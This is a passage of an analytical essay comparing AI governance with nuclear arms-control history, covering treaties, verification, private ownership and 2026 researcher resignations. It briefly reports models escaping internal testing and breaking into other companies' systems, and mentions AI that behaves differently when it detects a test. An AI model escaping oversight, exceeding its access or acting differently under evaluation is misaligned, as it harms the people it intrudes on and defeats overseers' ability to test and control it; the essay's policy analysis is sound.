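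Several critics cited by Hatz, including Kaushik, Sepasspour, Stewart, and Klyman and Piliero, think comparing AI to nuclear weapons does more harm than good. They object that nuclear weapons are a narrow military technology whereas AI has uses throughout the economy, that software is hard to detect, that private companies lead AI development, and that nobody can predict how AI will develop. If they are right, someone who uses the bomb as a model for AI will look for one dangerous material and two rival governments, and may miss dangers that involve neither.

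Hatz replies that differences can be instructive too, because learning that a nuclear policy would not work for AI is itself a lesson. That is true, but if every similarity and every difference is a lesson, no fact about AI could count against the comparison. Hatz's search also left out works that discussed the comparison without examining a nuclear case in depth, which probably favoured researchers who had found the history useful.

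A stricter test than resemblance is to identify what caused a nuclear outcome and ask whether the same cause is present in AI. The Trust failed to keep uranium from the Soviet Union because it did not control all the places that had ore. Whether chip controls will fail in the same way depends on who else can make chips.

### Owners, copies and customers

Private ownership of AI weakens the lessons of the Atomic Energy Act most, because Congress in 1946 had almost no private owners to compensate or persuade. It strengthens the lesson of dispersal, a policy Truman could have carried out alone if companies and the regions that depended on them had not defeated it. It also makes promises between governments less reliable, because a president who signs a treaty on AI has to make several very rich companies comply.

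So far, however, the companies have been more willing to ask for limits than the American government has been to set them. ABC News' *Tech leaders to UN* (2026) reports that Amodei and Altman urged the UN Security Council on 23 September 2026 to establish safeguards. Michael Kratsios, speaking for the United States, replied that worries about control did not justify pausing AI's development or constraining it with new global governance. In 1946, by contrast, the American government brought a plan for controlling atomic energy to the United Nations, and mining executives lobbied to soften it. The AI companies may be sincere, or they may be asking for rules they know will not come soon. Their response to a detailed bill that would cost them money would be a better test of their sincerity.

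Because people can copy software, it is much harder to control AI by holding or counting something. That weakens the case for secrecy laws and for inspections modelled on the IAEA's accounts of nuclear material. It strengthens Ord's warning about leaks, because the Soviet Union still had to wait for a reactor to make plutonium after its spies obtained a bomb design, and copying software involves no such wait.

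Wide civilian use of AI has more mixed effects. It makes a ban far more expensive than a ban on atomic energy would have been in 1946, when atomic energy had hardly any customers. It also blurs the line between dangerous and safe activities, and the Acheson–Lilienthal plan depended on that line. But it makes a bargain like Atoms for Peace more attractive. Few countries needed the fuel that Eisenhower's bank would have offered, whereas a country that accepted limits today in exchange for access to AI could use it immediately.

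### The speed of progress

Nuclear diplomacy was slow. The UNAEC talked for more than three years without a result, the test ban took almost five years from the opening of formal talks, and the IAEA carried out its first inspection more than eight years after Eisenhower's speech. Benton (2026) writes in *Why I left Anthropic's safety team to hold AI companies accountable* that AI agents smarter than any living person may exist within the next couple of years. If Benton is right, negotiations at the pace of the 1950s would finish too late to affect how anyone builds such agents.

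The speed of AI development most undermines Baker's hopeful lesson from the history of verification, that governments can start with an incomplete system and strengthen it later. The superpowers took 24 years to get from the test ban to on-site inspection. An AI agreement that improved that slowly would be weakest during the most dangerous period.

Preparation becomes more valuable for the same reason. Governments that already have a draft treaty, tested instruments and trained inspectors can use a brief opportunity, while those that start work after a crisis probably cannot. Learning from history in time may also become harder. Hatz observes that researchers first studied the 1940s and then moved on to the IAEA and the NPT, and suggests that the most relevant comparison may change faster than researchers can publish.

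### A danger that people dispute

In 1945 nobody could doubt that an atomic bomb would destroy a city. People still disagree about whether AI could cause a catastrophe, and Zaidi and Dafoe point out that the possible accidents are subtle, depend on theory, or sound fantastic. Axios' *Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans* (2026) reports that critics think Anthropic and OpenAI exaggerate the danger to raise their valuations and attract regulation that would favour them.

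This weakens any lesson drawn from how readily people listened to radical plans after Hiroshima. But people were more willing to listen to these plans than to agree to them. Most Americans opposed sharing the secret of the bomb, and the Soviet government sped up its own programme.

The campaign against nuclear tests is the more encouraging precedent for acting on a disputed danger. It grew after the Bravo test contaminated a single fishing boat, and three governments signed a treaty without settling how much harm fallout did. But they signed it nine years after Bravo, and it let them keep developing weapons.

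AI had visible accidents in 2026. The Center for AI Safety's *AISN #78* describes how models from OpenAI and Anthropic escaped internal testing and broke into other companies' systems, including Hugging Face's. These incidents are closer to the Bravo test than to Hiroshima. They have convinced many people that the danger is real, but a break-in at a software company frightens legislators less than the loss of a city would.

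### Whether more capability ever stops mattering

At some point, extra nuclear weapons stop adding much to a country's security. Once a country has enough protected missiles to destroy an attacker even after a surprise attack, it can tolerate being somewhat behind in numbers. Zaidi and Dafoe see no obvious plateau of this kind in the strategic value of AI.

Probably the most important difference for international agreements is that an AI lead of a few months may grow into a decisive one, if a country can use its best models to build better ones. The missile limits of 1972 were tolerable because a small disadvantage was not dangerous. If AI leads do grow this way, the country behind would see any freeze as a risk of permanent inferiority, and both countries would have more to gain from cheating. In that case, the treaties of 1963 to 1972 are weaker precedents for AI, and the failure of 1946,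 when one side's lead looked decisive, is a stronger one. Boudreaux and colleagues, whom Hatz cites, doubt that the major powers will reach an agreement like the NPT on AI until they share an understanding of what a stable balance would look like.

AI may still reach a plateau beyond which a further lead adds little, for instance because factories, armies and laboratories cannot move any faster. In 1949 the hydrogen bomb's explosive power seemed to have no limit, and physically it had none, but its military value levelled off because no target required an explosion equal to 50 million tons of TNT. Most warheads today are far smaller. But neither government can safely assume that AI will plateau, and each is likely to negotiate as if the lead will keep mattering.

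### Atomic scientists and AI researchers

The atomic scientists helped put civilians in charge of atomic energy, but they lost the arguments over using the bomb against Japan, secrecy and the hydrogen bomb. They were most successful when politicians had not yet made up their minds.

AI researchers have reached a much larger public. On 8 September 2026 Jacob Coxon, a 27-year-old who had spent three years at OpenAI and then Anthropic, announced his resignation on the social network X, writing that the two companies were "racing straight to self-improving superintelligence and gambling with our lives". *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that he did not call their safety work fake, but thought it was not enough to withstand the pressure of competition. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic (research on making AI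 systems do what people intend), replied that Coxon was right. Hubinger put the chance of AI killing everyone within a decade above 10%, and said Anthropic did not yet have a plan for superintelligence.

Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reports that Coxon left his employer two months before any of his shares in the company would have vested, so he would be hard to accuse of promoting it. Franck and his colleagues, by comparison, could warn only the government.

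More than 100 million people or accounts viewed Coxon's post within days, if X's count is accurate. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Why did this AI doomer moment break the internet*, compares this with 6.1 million views for Jan Leike's very similar resignation from OpenAI in 2024 and about 1 million for Mrinank Sharma's from Anthropic in February 2026. The message had hardly changed, but Americans had by then turned against data centres. In one poll, 64% said building them rapidly was not a good thing, and 77% worried about higher electricity prices. Lichtenberg also suggests that people may have found the warning more plausible because they kept seeing it. The size of the audience is therefore weak evidence of whether Coxon was right.

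The kind of support he attracted also matters. Many people who backed international control in 1946 did so for other reasons and soon dropped it. Opposition to AI that began with electricity bills could likewise fade if the companies built their own power stations. It had not faded by November, when the midterm elections favoured candidates who backed regulation, according to a headline in the Center for AI Safety's AI Safety Newsletter (2026).

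The results by early December were modest: a voluntary accord, several bills and many calls for action. In October, about 400 scientists, joined by Hinton and Bengio, asked for an international regulator (Nichols (2026), *Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio join 400 scientists calling for international AI regulator*). But only three months had passed. Three months after Hiroshima, the atomic scientists had not yet defeated the May–Johnson bill, and McMahon had not introduced his own bill.

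David Robinson, who had led the safety reports for 12 OpenAI launches, resigned in early October and proposed a different nuclear model. He wants AI companies to work with the rigour of nuclear power stations (The News International, *OpenAI safety leader who led 12 launch reports quits*, 2026). OpenAI finds problems by releasing its products and then improves its safeguards. Robinson argued in *The Atlantic* that this approach "guarantees periodic failures" and that the failures are growing as the systems become more capable (Bot Mutiny, *OpenAI Safety Employee Resigns, Saying the Company's 'Culture Is Broken'*, 2026). OpenAI replied that it continues to improve its safety measures.

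Robinson's proposal resembles a rule in modern nuclear regulation that some works in Hatz's review recommend for AI. The rule requires developers to show that certain risks are below a fixed level before going ahead. Reactor engineers can often do this because they know how pumps and valves fail. Nobody can yet make a comparable calculation for an AI system that may behave differently when it detects a test, so a regulator who applied the rule strictly would have to stop the most advanced work. That might be the right decision, but it would be much more radical than the comparison with power stations suggests.

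On 8 October, Bengio (2026) went further in *If you prioritize safety, leave frontier AI companies* and urged researchers to resign. He recalled Baruch's speech and wrote that the plan had failed because neither side would step out of the race first, which leaves out the dispute over inspection. His main argument is that the companies' safety research does too little to slow the race and sometimes gives way to the aim of making the next model easier to release. He also offers an alternative, his own non-profit LawZero, to which Canada and Germany have committed more than $200 million.

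Resignations would probably not slow AI companies much by themselves. If a company lost a tenth of its researchers and replaced them within six months, it would fall about 18 days behind, assuming progress depended only on the number of researchers. The atomic scientists had even less power to slow the work by resigning, because the bomb already existed by the time most of them spoke out. When Oppenheimer's committee refused to support the hydrogen bomb, Teller and others built it.

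Resignations are more valuable as testimony, but each one also removes someone who could report what the company does next. Bengio concedes that people inside the companies have far more information than the public, and outsiders would rely on them to learn that a company had broken a promise to slow down. If everyone who worried about safety left, the remaining staff would be less likely to report a violation. Benton partly avoided this problem by leaving Anthropic for METR, which has examined some of Anthropic's internal data. Evaluators can speak more freely than employees, but they see only what the company agrees to show them.
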